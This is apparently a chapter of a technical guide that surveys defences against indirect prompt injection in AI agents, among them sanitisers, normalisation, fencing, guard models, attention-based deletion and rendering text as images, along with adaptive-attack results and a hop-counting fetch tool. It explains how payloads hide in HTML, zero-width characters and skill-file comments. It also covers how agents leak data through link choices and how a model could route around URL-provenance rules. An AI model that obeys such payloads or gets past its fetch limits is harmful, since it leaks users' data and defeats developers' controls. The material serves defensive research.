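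GitHub says its filters cover issues and pull requests, but files can carry the same kind of hidden text. *When Skills Lie* (2026) tested a skill file with a payload in a comment at the end. Models that received the file's source tried to make the tool calls specified in the comment. They stopped when the developer added a short instruction to treat skills as untrusted and not to take sensitive actions.

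Saved memory also needs sanitising each time the agent reads it, because the agent may have saved a note before the developer added a filter, or from a source that the filter didn't cover. Search results need sanitising too, because a site's owner writes the title and description that appear there. A payload in either could reach the model before the agent has opened any page.

GitHub's server also has an optional lockdown mode that, in public repositories, shows the agent only content from people who can change the project's code. This can keep out a visible instruction like order 5, which sanitising can't, but it also hides honest bug reports from everyone else.

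### Removing text because of its wording

Most of the pipeline deals with where text is and how it looks, but some sanitisers also delete sentences because of what they say. *SPILLWAY* uses rules to find text in a tool result that addresses the agent about its task, dictates a tool call or claims that someone's bank account has changed, and replaces it with a harmless placeholder. When a clause addresses the agent, *SPILLWAY* removes everything from that clause to the end of the tool result, including any legitimate information. An attacker could therefore suppress the rest of a page by placing such a clause near the top.

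One of *SPILLWAY*'s rules matches the template that its test set uses to mark injections. Such a rule improves the test result but won't help against attackers who don't use it.

### ResumeShield

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, combines wording rules with structural ones in a sanitiser for CVs that employers' software scores with a language model. It has four stages:

1. It parses the document and keeps only what a browser would display.
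2. It deletes invisible formatting characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones.
3. It searches for phrases that address the evaluator, such as a demand for a certain score, and replaces them with a visible marker so that a person can see that something was removed.
4. It puts the remaining text between a pair of markers, which Barach calls a fence. The employer's instructions, outside the fence, say that the model must not follow anything inside it. The sanitiser first deletes any copies of the markers from the CV.

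Stage 2 is risky for text that isn't in English, because replacing look-alike letters could corrupt a name written in Cyrillic.

The test set contains 104 synthetic documents, of which 32 are clean. The other 72 each hide a payload using one of nine methods, with eight documents for each method. Half of the payloads use well-known phrases, and the other half are paraphrases that Barach wrote to get past the phrase list. An attack counts as successful if the screener obeys the payload, raises the score by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the clean version, or moves the candidate into the top category.

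| Defence | Successful attacks (of 72) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100% |
| Phrase removal only | 44 | 61.1% |
| Removal of undisplayed text only | 24 | 33.3% |
| Stages 1 to 3 | 12 | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0 | 0% |
| All four stages | 0 | 0% |

The design of the test set explains the results in the middle rows. Six of the nine hiding methods, including white text and comments, depend on HTML, so stage 1 removes the 48 payloads that use them. The remaining 24 use zero-width characters, look-alike letters or plain visible text. Stage 2 turns the disguised ones back into normal words, and stage 3 then removes the 12 with familiar phrases but misses the 12 paraphrases.

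The zeros are much less informative, because the screener in these tests was a short program, rather than a language model, that obeyed instructions outside the fence and ignored those inside it. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to obey some instructions inside a fence, but still concludes that fencing is more effective than filtering. That ranking also depends on the simulated screener. If a real model obeyed half of the payloads inside a fence, the fence alone would let through three times as many attacks as the filters.

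A separate detector, which flags suspicious CVs for human review, found 68 of the 72 injected documents and raised no false alarms. The four it missed were visible paraphrases. Barach calls this a concealment dilemma for attackers. A paraphrase gets past the phrase list, but hiding it sets off the other checks, and leaving it visible means a recruiter might read it. The dilemma is weaker on web pages that nobody reads closely.

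Sanitising took 0.145 milliseconds per document, though the documents averaged only 462 characters. This first version of the sanitiser doesn't handle PDF or word-processor files, which many people use for CVs. It also can't detect a false qualification in visible text, because the model is supposed to read the visible text of a CV.

### enclawed

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, presents a modified version of OpenClaw for organisations such as banks and hospitals. It includes a function that cleans text from messages, retrieved documents and tools before the text enters a prompt. The function works in this order:

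1. It replaces control characters, except tabs, with the symbol that Unicode reserves for unreadable characters.
2. It deletes characters that reverse the direction of text.
3. It deletes five zero-width characters.
4. It puts a marker in front of any line that begins with a role name and a colon, so that the model treats the line as a quotation.
5. It puts a zero-width character in front of any line that consists of three backticks, so that the line can't close a code block around the text.

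The function doesn't parse HTML, so comments and text hidden by CSS pass through. Its list of characters also leaves out the Unicode tag characters.

The order of the steps also causes problems. Metere's definition of control characters in step 1 includes the line break. If the function replaces line breaks, the text becomes one long line, and steps 4 and 5 have no later lines to check. The code may make an exception that Metere's description omits. Any later sanitiser that deletes zero-width characters will also remove the one from step 5 and restore the code fence.

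The function is meant to make common tricks show up as visible text instead of acting as signals to the model. Metere doesn't claim that it stops prompt injection, which he calls an open research problem. Another function reports suspicious phrases, such as orders in capital letters to ignore earlier messages, but doesn't change the text. The framework passes all 356 of its tests, 95 of which simulate attacks. These tests check whether the code behaves as intended, not whether a model still obeys a payload after the function has cleaned the text around it.

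## How much of the problem does sanitising remove?

In a test by Guo and Wei, sanitising retrieved pages cut the average attack success rate from 24.9% to 13.1%, and combining sanitising with two other defences cut the rate to 4.7%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used visible instructions.

### Sanitising, normalising and citing

The test collection has 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, with payloads in five carriers. The payload is visible in about half of the pages. A RAG system searches the pages by keyword or by embedding and passes the best matches to one of four open models (two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B). The prompt always includes an instruction not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, so even the "undefended" system has some protection.

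Guo and Wei then switched three defences on and off: Unicode normalisation, the rest of sanitising, and a requirement that the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer. The system regenerates any sentence without a citation.

| Carrier | No added defence | Sanitising | Normalising | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text moved off-screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
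| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each cleaning step works on a different set of carriers and has almost no effect on the rest. Screen-reader labels got past both steps, probably because the sanitiser left them in. Guo and Wei give no average for the two steps together or for the citation rule alone. Taking the lower of the two steps' rates for each carrier gives an average of about 10%, so the citation rule may account for the final drop of about five percentage points.

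Sanitising and normalising only slightly reduced the system's performance. The share of questions it could answer fell by about two percentage points, and relevant pages ranked slightly lower in its searches. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median time of about one second. Retrieving 10 results instead of 3 made the HTML carriers slightly more successful, but with all three defences the success rate stayed between 3% and 5%.

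These systems search once and then answer, so the test doesn't directly measure recursive injection. Sanitising and normalising would work the same way on every page an agent opens. The citation rule might not help, because it checks the answer's sentences, and a recursive injection makes the agent fetch another page before there is an answer to check.

### Warnings, delimiters, paraphrasing and guard models

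*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences that don't try to remove the payload. The agents worked in a command line on tasks such as debugging and deploying software, and encountered payloads in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. With no defence, agents built on 19 models followed the payload's instructions in an average of 19.6% of runs.

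To test the defences, Nguyen and colleagues used five models and picked 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. This made the rate without defences much higher, at 58.2%.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Warnings | Tells the agent not to follow instructions in what it reads | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Puts markers around each tool result to show where it came from | 25.7% |
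| Paraphrasing | Rewrites each tool result in other words | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Has a safety classifier check the text | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | Has another safety classifier check the text | 44.0% |

Paraphrasing made two of the five models slightly easier to attack. This isn't very surprising, since a good paraphrase preserves the original request. The guard models are built to detect harmful conversations, and an instruction in a setup file to perform an extra step doesn't look like one.

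Warnings worked best, but their effect on the agents' ordinary work was unpredictable. With the warnings, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9. Warnings also don't always help this much, since Guo and Wei's models were given a warning and still followed about a quarter of the payloads.

The rates also depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had worked in their own simple agent, this time in Claude Code or Codex with the same models. Only 22.4% worked again. Some of that drop may be chance, since each attack had run only once before and a single lucky success was enough to include it.

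### Having another model remove the instructions

A second model can look for instructions that don't belong in a document and remove them, instead of paraphrasing everything. This needs no list of phrases or carriers, so in principle it also works on visible text.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested DataFilter, which rewrites a document to leave out injections. The test documents contained injected instructions to call a tool, and the attacks used three templates that an automated attacker had found. The attacks succeeded in 71.4% to 87.5% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in 12.5% to 32.1% with DataFilter. The share of documents about which the models answered every question correctly also fell, from between 96% and 99% to 87% or 88%, presumably because the rewriting lost some of the content. PromptLocate, which tries to find and delete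 only the injected passage, barely changed the attacks' success rate.

Simpler payloads are easier to remove. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to find and delete injections that used familiar tricks, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions. The attacks' success rate against five small models fell from 60.8–85.9% to about 10%. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested two lighter filters, a keyword list and a small classifier, that delete instruction-like sentences. Models then followed fewer of the 17 types of injection tested, and most of the legitimate text remained, but some injections still worked.

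The main weakness is that the cleaning model has to read the payload, so an attacker can try to inject that model first. The model also has to distinguish hostile instructions from harmless ones, and it can misjudge them because some ordinary pages, such as recipes, consist almost entirely of instructions.

### Finding the payload in the model's attention

When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token an attention score, which controls how much that token influences the result. Zhong and colleagues use these scores to find the words that the model is treating as an instruction. Their system, Rennervate, works in four steps:

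1. The model reads the user's request and the retrieved text and begins a response. Rennervate records the attention scores from up to the first 32 tokens of that response.
2. A small detector, with fewer than a million parameters, uses the scores to decide whether each token of the retrieved text belongs to an injection.
3. Rennervate averages each result with those of the neighbouring tokens, so that one stray mistake matters less.
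4. It deletes the tokens that still look injected, and the model answers from what is left.

With Rennervate, the attack success rate on the same five models dropped to between 0% and 0.2%. These are the lowest rates of any method here, but the payloads were easy. Each was a trivia question with a known answer, such as what the first month is called, and Zhong and colleagues had trained the detector on 100,000 examples made in much the same way. On other kinds of text, the rate ranged from 0% to 23.9%.

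Deletion can also damage the text. A judging model compared answers based on cleaned documents with answers based on documents that had never contained a payload. It chose the answers from cleaned documents 44% to 47% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. When the task was to correct grammar and the payload included its own sentences, the figure fell as low as 1.9%, because parts of those sentences remained.

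Most developers who use a commercial model through an API can't see its attention scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest running a small open model alongside it and using that model's attention to clean the text. In an agent, the model begins its response before the payload has been removed, so the software must not carry out any tool call in that first draft.

### Cleaning code

Code is hard to sanitise because an attacker can put a payload in a comment, quoted text or a variable name, and a program needs at least two of these to run. *CodeSentinel* therefore parses the code into a tree and runs up to three checks on each of these parts, and on blocks that look important but do little, stopping as soon as a part fails one.

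The first check looks for known phrases, invisible characters and blocks with little connection to the rest of the program. The second looks for odd text. A small local model q gives each token zᵢ a surprise score,

rᵢ = −log q(zᵢ | the text before zᵢ),

which is high when the model did not expect the token. *CodeSentinel* looks at the most surprising tokens in each part separately, because a short payload would hardly affect the average for a whole file.

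The third check is for text that looks natural. It replaces a part n with something neutral, such as a meaningless variable name, and measures how much the local model's prediction changes:

s(n) = JSD(π(X), π(X⁽ⁿ⁾)).

Here X is the original input, X⁽ⁿ⁾ is the input with n replaced, and π is the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. If renaming one variable changes the model's answer from "vulnerable" to "safe", the answer depended too much on the old name. This check can therefore catch attacks that contain no instruction.

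In tests with commercial models, the attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 7.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1 Codex mini and from 24.1% to 8.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Clean code still compiled after sanitising, but the share of correct solutions on one set of programming problems fell by 6.2 percentage points. The system also works on one context at a time, so it can miss a payload that an attacker has spread over several files. The same problem would arise with a retrieval agent reading a chain of pages.

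### Showing the text as a picture

Pictionary, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, turns every tool result into a picture of black text on a white background, without removing anything. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. The model can read the picture, but it is less likely to follow instructions in it.

Zhang and colleagues gave six models two conflicting instructions, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog, one as text and the other as a picture of text. The models followed the text instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the picture. When the picture contained the only instruction, they nearly always followed it, so they had no trouble reading it.

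Models probably follow pictured instructions less often than written ones because they learn to follow instructions mostly from written examples. In one Qwen model, this training raised the success rate of text payloads from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of pictured payloads only from 0% to 4.8%. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions in pictures, the success rate of pictured payloads rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. A company that trains its models to work from screenshots might unintentionally weaken the defence.

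Pictionary cut the success rate of the three templates used to test DataFilter to 3.6% on all three models, with almost no loss of correct answers. Results were more mixed on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 83.1% to 41.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 29.2% to 7.7% on GPT-5.4 mini.

Copying exact characters from a picture is harder for a model than understanding the text. Pictionary hardly affected performance on a set of customer-service tasks, but two of the three models solved 9 or 10 percentage points fewer of the software problems from GitHub. Web addresses also have to be copied exactly, so an agent that follows links might sometimes request the wrong page. Pictures cost more to process than text, though in Zhang and colleagues' measurements the total cost never more than doubled. The defence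 doesn't help if the attacker's text is already in a picture, such as a screenshot or a scanned document.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of the results so far come from payloads written before the test. A real attacker can try a payload, see what happens and change it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get harmful answers. Their attacks repeatedly propose texts, score them and use the best to propose more. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with several automated methods and also held a competition with more than 500 people.

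The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including three of the four detectors they tried. The fourth detector let through 71%. In a smaller set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case.

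None of the 12 defences removes text by fixed rules, so the study doesn't show that a sanitiser would fail in the same way. It is relevant, though, to warnings and to the delimiters often placed around sanitised text. The next table compares its result for delimiters with those of other tests that included adaptive attackers, who changed their payloads to get round a defence.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | How the attackers adapted |
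|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitising | 12.0% | 15.8% | A set of reworked payloads |
| Sanitising, normalising and citing | 4.3% | 5.4% | The same set |
| Delimiters | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Automated search |
| Deletion by attention | 0% to 0.2% | 0% to 19% | At most 20 or 70 attempts |
| Text as pictures | 0% to 49.2% | 9.5% to 97.8% | Two automated methods and 144 hours of expert work |

The rows can't be compared directly because the models, the tasks and above all the attackers' effort differ. Attackers who could only see the output had at most 70 attempts against Rennervate. In another test, attackers could see inside both the model and the detector and succeeded at most 5% of the time, but they used only one optimisation method. Nasr and colleagues put no comparable limit on their attackers. Until someone attacks Rennervate that hard, its low figures show only that it resists a modest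 effort.

Zhang and colleagues tested Pictionary more strictly. They pooled every payload that their programs and seven experts had found, and counted a case as lost if any payload worked. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 97.6% of cases with text and 9.5% with pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 100% with text and 97.8% with pictures. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already much harder to attack with text, and pictures lowered their losses by only two or three percentage points.

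*CodeSentinel* also became worse at telling payloads from harmless code when the attacker put several copies of the payload in the file, because neutralising one copy then changes little. Its score fell from 0.82 to 0.62. The paper calls this score AUROC in one place and F1 in another, but 0.82 matches its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Later work hasn't found a general solution. *PISmith* (2026) tested a range of defences against an automated attacker trained by trial and error, and reports that none of them both stopped the attacker and left the model useful. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that deletes passages unrelated to the user's question. In the developers' own test, an attacker who knew how the filter worked wrote payloads on the document's topic and succeeded 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on a version with longer documents.

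Nguyen and colleagues tested every defence against the same 20 attacks, and the comparison of DataFilter with Pictionary also used fixed templates. The defences could rank differently against attacks tailored to each one.

A fixed rule fails differently from a detector. If a sanitiser deletes every comment, an attacker can't get one through by rewording it, and has to find a mistake in the parser or use another carrier. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in a test of direct injection. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed, the best of them after about 250 rounds, while a filter on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

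Guo and Wei's adaptive test is the only test here that includes rule-based sanitising. It used 2,350 real web pages. Reworking the payloads raised the attack success rate by 3.8 percentage points with sanitising and 6.2 points without it, so most of the gain seems to have come from more persuasive wording, not from getting round the sanitiser. But the attackers did not know the system's prompt, and Guo and Wei leave fully informed attackers to future work.

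### Requests in plain view

An injection can also be an ordinary visible sentence, like "order 5" in the kettle review. A rule that deleted every visible request would also delete legitimate ones, such as "see the safety instructions before you begin". Rules can remove hidden text, but removing a visible payload requires judging what it means, and adaptive attackers have done best against the methods that do this.

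In Guo and Wei's analysis, visible commands made up 49% of the attacks that still worked after the defences. Another 31% used disguised characters inside code, where normalising can miss them. In the remaining 20%, the user's question happened to resemble the request in the payload. The citation rule helped most with visible commands, cutting their success by 78%, but the limitation described earlier still applies to agents that fetch pages.

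Barach argues about CVs that an attacker who can't hide a payload has to leave it where a person might see it. The same argument could support sanitisers, but it depends on people reading the page and recognising the payload as an attack, and none of these studies measured how often they do.

There is reason to think they often wouldn't. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful payloads were not obviously harmful and didn't openly contradict the user. Some were disguised as company policy, others as a step the agent had to complete first. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 often treated such steps as part of its task. It carried out 26.3% of the attacks and still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user looking only at the result would usually have had no reason to read the files.

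The reply also depends on people and agents seeing the same page. An attacker's server can send them different pages, as Paul's coffee-shop site did, and then the attacker doesn't need to hide the text.

In a recursive injection, sanitising therefore helps more with page A than with page B. On a busy shared site, page A's visible text has to be tolerable to other readers, while page B can be on the attacker's server with its instructions in visible text.

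## How can the number and reach of an agent's retrievals be limited?

In the kettle example, page B can do harm only if the agent opens it. Even if a sanitiser leaves page A's visible request in place, the software that fetches pages can still block the retrieval. A developer can limit how many links deep the agent may go from a starting page, how many retrievals it may make in total, which links it may choose from, which sites it may visit and how much text it takes in from each page.

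### Five limits

These limits control different things, and an attacker can work within any one of them.

| Limit | What it controls | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hops from a root | How far a chain of pages can lead the agent | Use the root itself, or many pages one hop away |
| Total calls | How many requests the agent makes | Put the payload on an early page |
| Links open to choice | How much each choice of link can reveal | Offer a single link, to page B |
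| Permitted sites | Which servers receive requests and supply text | Post on a permitted site |
| Text admitted per page | How much of a page reaches the model | Put a short payload at the top |

The limits also affect each other. Suppose a tool keeps ten links from each page and allows five fetches after the root. If the agent can use only the root's ten links, its choices can reveal at most 5 · log₂(10) ≈ 16.6 bits, by the formula given earlier for leaks through links. But each page it opens adds ten more links, and the old ones are still in its context window. By the fifth fetch it can choose from 50 links, and the maximum rises to log₂(10 · 20 · 30 · 40 · 50) ≈ 23.5 bits, about the same as five letters from an alphabet of 26. A hop limit of one brings the maximum back to 16.6 bits, because the tool refuses the links on the later pages.

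A text limit is more effective against long lists of links than against payloads. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the tool Claude uses to read web pages, gives the size of an average 10 kB page as about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. At that rate, a limit of 10,000 tokens admits about 40,000 characters. That would cut short the list of 17,576 links from the earlier example, but it would leave room for a one-sentence payload and 676 links of 30 characters, one for each pair of letters.

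A tool can also return selected text from a page instead of cutting the page off at a fixed length. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, an October 2025 blog post based on watching the tools run, describes how Claude Code's WebFetch takes an address and a question and returns only an answer with a few details about the fetch. This keeps most of the page out of the agent's context window. But the model that extracts the answer has to read the page, so a payload could still influence what it returns.

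### A fetch tool that counts hops

The following tool applies all five limits. It keeps a table, `hops`, with a hop number for every address it has learned.

```
for each address the user typed:
    hops[address] = 0                                  (1)

fetch(address):
    if address is not in hops: refuse                  (2)
    if hops[address] > hop_limit: refuse               (3)
    if the address's site is not permitted: refuse
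    if calls_made >= call_budget: refuse
    calls_made = calls_made + 1
    reply = request(address), not following redirects
    n = hops[address] + 1                              (4)
    if reply is a redirect:
        record(reply.target, n)
        return fetch(reply.target)                     (5)
    for each of the first max_links links in reply:
        record(link, n)                                (6)
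    return sanitise(reply, address, max_text)

record(address, n):
    if address is not in hops or n < hops[address]:
        hops[address] = n                              (7)
```

Addresses the user typed are roots, so line 1 gives them the number 0. Line 2 refuses any address the tool hasn't encountered. The match has to be exact, including everything after a question mark, because the model could otherwise add private data to a known address. Line 3 applies the hop limit.

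Line 4 adds one to the page's number to get the number for anything the page leads to. Line 5 sends a redirect's target through the same checks as any other address, and line 6 records the links. If the agent finds the same address by two routes, line 7 keeps the smaller number. Without that condition, a page one hop away that linked back to the root would change the root's number to 2.

The sanitiser applies the text limit before it adds the closing marker, so that shortening the text can't remove the marker.

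Suppose a user types the address of a kettle's product page, which links to a manual and some test results. The test results have moved, so their old address redirects to a page on a laboratory's site, where an attacker has put a payload.

| Address | How the tool learned it | Hop number | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1 | Limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | The user typed it | 0 | Read | Read | Read |
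| Manual | Link on the product page | 1 | Refused | Read | Read |
| Old address of the test results | Link on the product page | 1 | Refused | Requested, but contains only the redirect | Requested, then redirects |
| Laboratory's page | Redirect | 2 | Never discovered | Refused | Read |

With a limit of one, the server at the old address still receives a request, but the model never sees the payload. With a limit of two, the model reads the payload and may follow it. If the payload names another page, that page gets the number 3, so the tool refuses to retrieve it. A limit of two can therefore keep the injection on the laboratory's page from becoming recursive, although it can't prevent the injection itself.

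Many sites redirect from an old form of an address to a new one. If every redirect counted as a hop, an agent with a limit of zero could not read such a page even when the user had asked for it by name. The tool could choose not to count redirects within the same host, but on a host where anyone can publish, this would give an attacker an uncounted hop.

### Where the count can be lost

The tool can only count hops it can track. If an address loses its hop count on the way to the agent and the tool then treats it as a root, the count restarts from zero.

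This can happen through a search. Page A might give no address and simply ask the agent to search for an odd phrase that appears only on page B. If the software treats all search results as roots, page B gets the number 0. Inspecting the search terms isn't a reliable remedy, since Zhou and colleagues changed agents' searches without planting any instruction. A safer rule is to give each search result a number one higher than that of the most distant document the agent has read during the task:

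h(result) = 1 + max h(d).

Here d ranges over everything the agent has read, and the user's question counts as 0. The rule is strict enough that a hop limit of 1 could block the answer to the earlier question about a film director's university. That question may take two searches, and the second set of results would get the number 2. Longer research would need a much higher limit or occasional approval from the user.

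If the fetching software follows redirects automatically, the tool doesn't count them, because it checks only the first address. The code fixes this by turning off automatic redirects and repeating every check on the target. Anthropic does something similar in Managed Agents, its service for running agents. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), since 20 October an address reached through a redirect has had to pass both the organisation's list of permitted sites and the agent's own.

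A shortened link is a redirect that another company runs, and its address doesn't show the destination. Permission to visit the shortening service shouldn't extend to everything its links lead to, so the tool has to check the destination site too. If a separate tool expands the link, the full address should get the short link's number plus one.

The tool above needs no separate rule for text that imitates a redirect. In veganmosfet's chain, the model decoded a string to get the third page's address. The tool would refuse that address because it was not among the links the tool had recorded.

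The count is lost when an agent saves a note to memory, because the note doesn't record how far away its source was. The software should therefore store with each note the distance of the farthest document the agent had read when it wrote the note. Any address in the note then gets that number plus one.

The same rule works for a file that the agent writes and later reads, but the software has to keep the number outside the file, where the agent can't edit it. If a file has no number, perhaps because it is older than the rule, the tool can refuse the addresses in it until the user types them. Anthropic has used a blunter rule for Managed Agents since 7 October 2026. It doesn't accept an address that appears only in an attached document or in the output of a tool that reads files or runs commands.

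A sub-agent, which another agent starts to do part of a task, gets an empty table and a fresh call budget by default. Developers can prevent this by making all the agents working on a task share one table and one budget. The software must also distinguish the user's messages from the main agent's. A sub-agent often receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so a tool could treat an address that the main agent made up as one that the user typed.

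Shared budgets matter more when one agent can start many others. Since 9 October 2026, developers have been able to let a Managed Agents agent write a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results. A limit of five fetches per agent would allow 500 fetches in total if the program started 100 agents.

### Requests that bypass the fetch tool

An agent may be able to reach the web without its fetch tool. In Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, the fetch tool failed and the agent downloaded the attacker's archive with a command-line tool, so counting hops in the fetch tool would have made no difference. The developer would have to block all other network access or send it through the same checks.

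Some requests happen without the agent deciding to make them. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes a test in which software previewed web addresses automatically. The attack caused an unintended request with a probability of about 0.89, while the user saw a harmless reply. Checks that looked only at the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks. Limits on retrieval therefore need to cover previews and images too, even if the developer doesn't think of them as tool calls.

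The attacker in *Silent Egress* could split the private data across several requests, which made the leak less reliable but helped it get past checks on individual requests. A call budget therefore has to count requests over the whole task.

### Why the limit has to be outside the model

A developer could tell the model not to go more than two links from the user's page, but the model would then have to keep an accurate count while reading text that attackers wrote to mislead it. For example, a page might claim that it belongs to the original site, or that the user has already approved an exception.

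This is similar to an email that outside researchers used to attack ChatGPT in 2025, which said that the user's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles from approved addresses. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing when the user had asked for research on the day's emails.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Because customers may mislead the worker, a separate system caps the refunds, even when the worker believes a false story. A fetch tool can likewise block the third hop even when a page has misled the model.

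The agent must also have no control over the code that enforces the limit. An agent that can edit the table of hop numbers or restart the tool with a higher limit can undo the protection. A refusal shouldn't stop the agent from doing other work. When Anthropic's tool refuses an address, Claude receives an error message and continues its turn, so it can look for another source. It might also try to get the page another way, which is another reason to limit its other tools.

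### Which addresses Anthropic's fetch tool accepts

Anthropic's web fetch tool has a URL provenance rule, which lets an agent fetch a URL only if it came from an approved source. *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, covers version `web_fetch_20260318`. By default, the tool accepts URLs from user messages, earlier search results and fetched pages, and client-side tools, which the developer's own software runs. It doesn't accept a URL that appears only in Claude's own output or in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.

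After The Memory Heist, Anthropic stopped the Claude app from following links in fetched pages, but the API still allows this by default.

| Where the address appeared | Claude app | API, by default | Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Search results | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| A page that Claude fetched earlier | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
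| Only in Claude's own output | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The app's column follows Willison's account of July 2026. The difference may be deliberate, since a developer might need an agent that can browse from page to page. But a developer who has read about the app's fix could wrongly assume it also protects applications built on the API.

The newest version lets developers change the rule through a setting called `url_sources`. It has separate entries for user messages, client-side tools and Anthropic's own search and fetch tools, and each entry accepts everything by default. The following setting gives roughly the app's rule:

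```
"url_sources": {
  "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" },
  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "only",
    "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search" }]
  }
}
```

The first entry rejects addresses from the developer's tools. The second accepts addresses from search results but not from fetched pages. Neither entry covers user messages because the tool accepts addresses from them by default. If the developer set both entries to `none`, the tool would accept addresses only from user messages. Willison (2025) had hoped for a rule like that when Anthropic released the tool, although it wouldn't help if the developer pasted a stranger's email into the user's message.

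Leaving client-side tools approved lets Claude get around the rule against invented addresses. If Claude writes a program that prints an address and the developer's software runs it, the address comes back as a tool result, and the fetch tool accepts it. An error message that quotes Claude's text has the same effect. Anthropic suggests excluding the tool that runs code, or all client-side tools.

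None of these settings records how many hops a page is from a root. Rejecting links found in fetched pages works like a hop limit of zero, with search results also counted as roots. Accepting those links lets the agent follow a chain of any length until another limit stops it. A developer who wants a limit of exactly one or two hops has to write a fetch tool that counts hops.

The tool also blocks addresses that seem to contain a password or secret key, unless the key appears in the system prompt or the text of a user message. This may catch an address containing a whole key, but not a series of links that each stand for one character of the key.

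### Limits on fetches, sites and text

The `max_uses` setting limits the number of fetches in a turn, and it has no default. Failed fetches count towards the limit, and a turn can cover several API requests. With a limit of 5, a conversation with ten user messages can therefore include 50 fetches. Dynamic filtering, in which Claude writes code to select parts of a page before they enter the context window, is an exception. When a turn continues in a new request, fetches that this code made in the turn's earlier requests don't count.

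Managed Agents have the fetch tool on by default but don't support `max_uses`, so developers who want to limit the number of fetches must do it another way.

Another setting, `allowed_domains`, restricts the tool to certain sites. An entry for `example.com` also covers every subdomain, such as `docs.example.com`. This can be too broad for a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain, because one entry would allow every customer's site. An entry can also be limited to a path, such as `example.com/blog`. Anthropic advises developers to use plain Latin letters in these lists, since a domain with a Cyrillic "а" can look the same as the real one.

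Managed Agents have a second list, `allowed_hosts`, for agents with limited network access, and it matches names differently. An entry for `example.com` covers only that host. To include subdomains, the developer must start the entry with `*.`. Since 7 October 2026, this list has also applied to web searches and fetches. If a site is on the fetch tool's list but not in `allowed_hosts`, Anthropic refuses to start the session.

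Search and fetching can still have separate controls in other products. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes Claude Desktop when a company runs it through another provider. The sandbox's network allowlist controls fetching (the sandbox is the isolated environment around the agent), but the provider runs searches on its own servers. Text from a site outside the allowlist might therefore reach the model in a search result.

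The last of these settings, `max_content_tokens`, truncates long pages. The limit is approximate and applies only to text, so it doesn't shorten PDFs. Anthropic estimates that a 500 kB research paper contains about 125,000 tokens, which leaves an attacker plenty of space for injected instructions.

### What a cap on calls or turns counts

LangGraph's `recursion_limit` counts steps, so the number of turns it allows depends on how the developer has built the agent's loop. Rashidi's setting of 17 allowed five turns of three steps each, but it would allow only three turns if each took four steps.

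Other agent kits cap turns directly, but a turn can contain several fetches if the model calls several tools at once. Even a single call can involve several requests. According to Mintlify's documentation of Claude Code, one call to the web search tool can perform up to eight searches. To limit what leaves the system, a developer should therefore count outgoing requests, and should set the limit explicitly so that a new release can't change it.

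The protection a retrieval limit gives also depends on when it resets. In 2024 ChatGPT could open at most ten addresses per prompt. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack that sent one character per address, so it could leak ten characters with each prompt. A limit of ten addresses for the whole session would have capped the leak at ten characters, but it would also have stopped a user who had more than ten links to check.

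### OpenAI's index of public addresses

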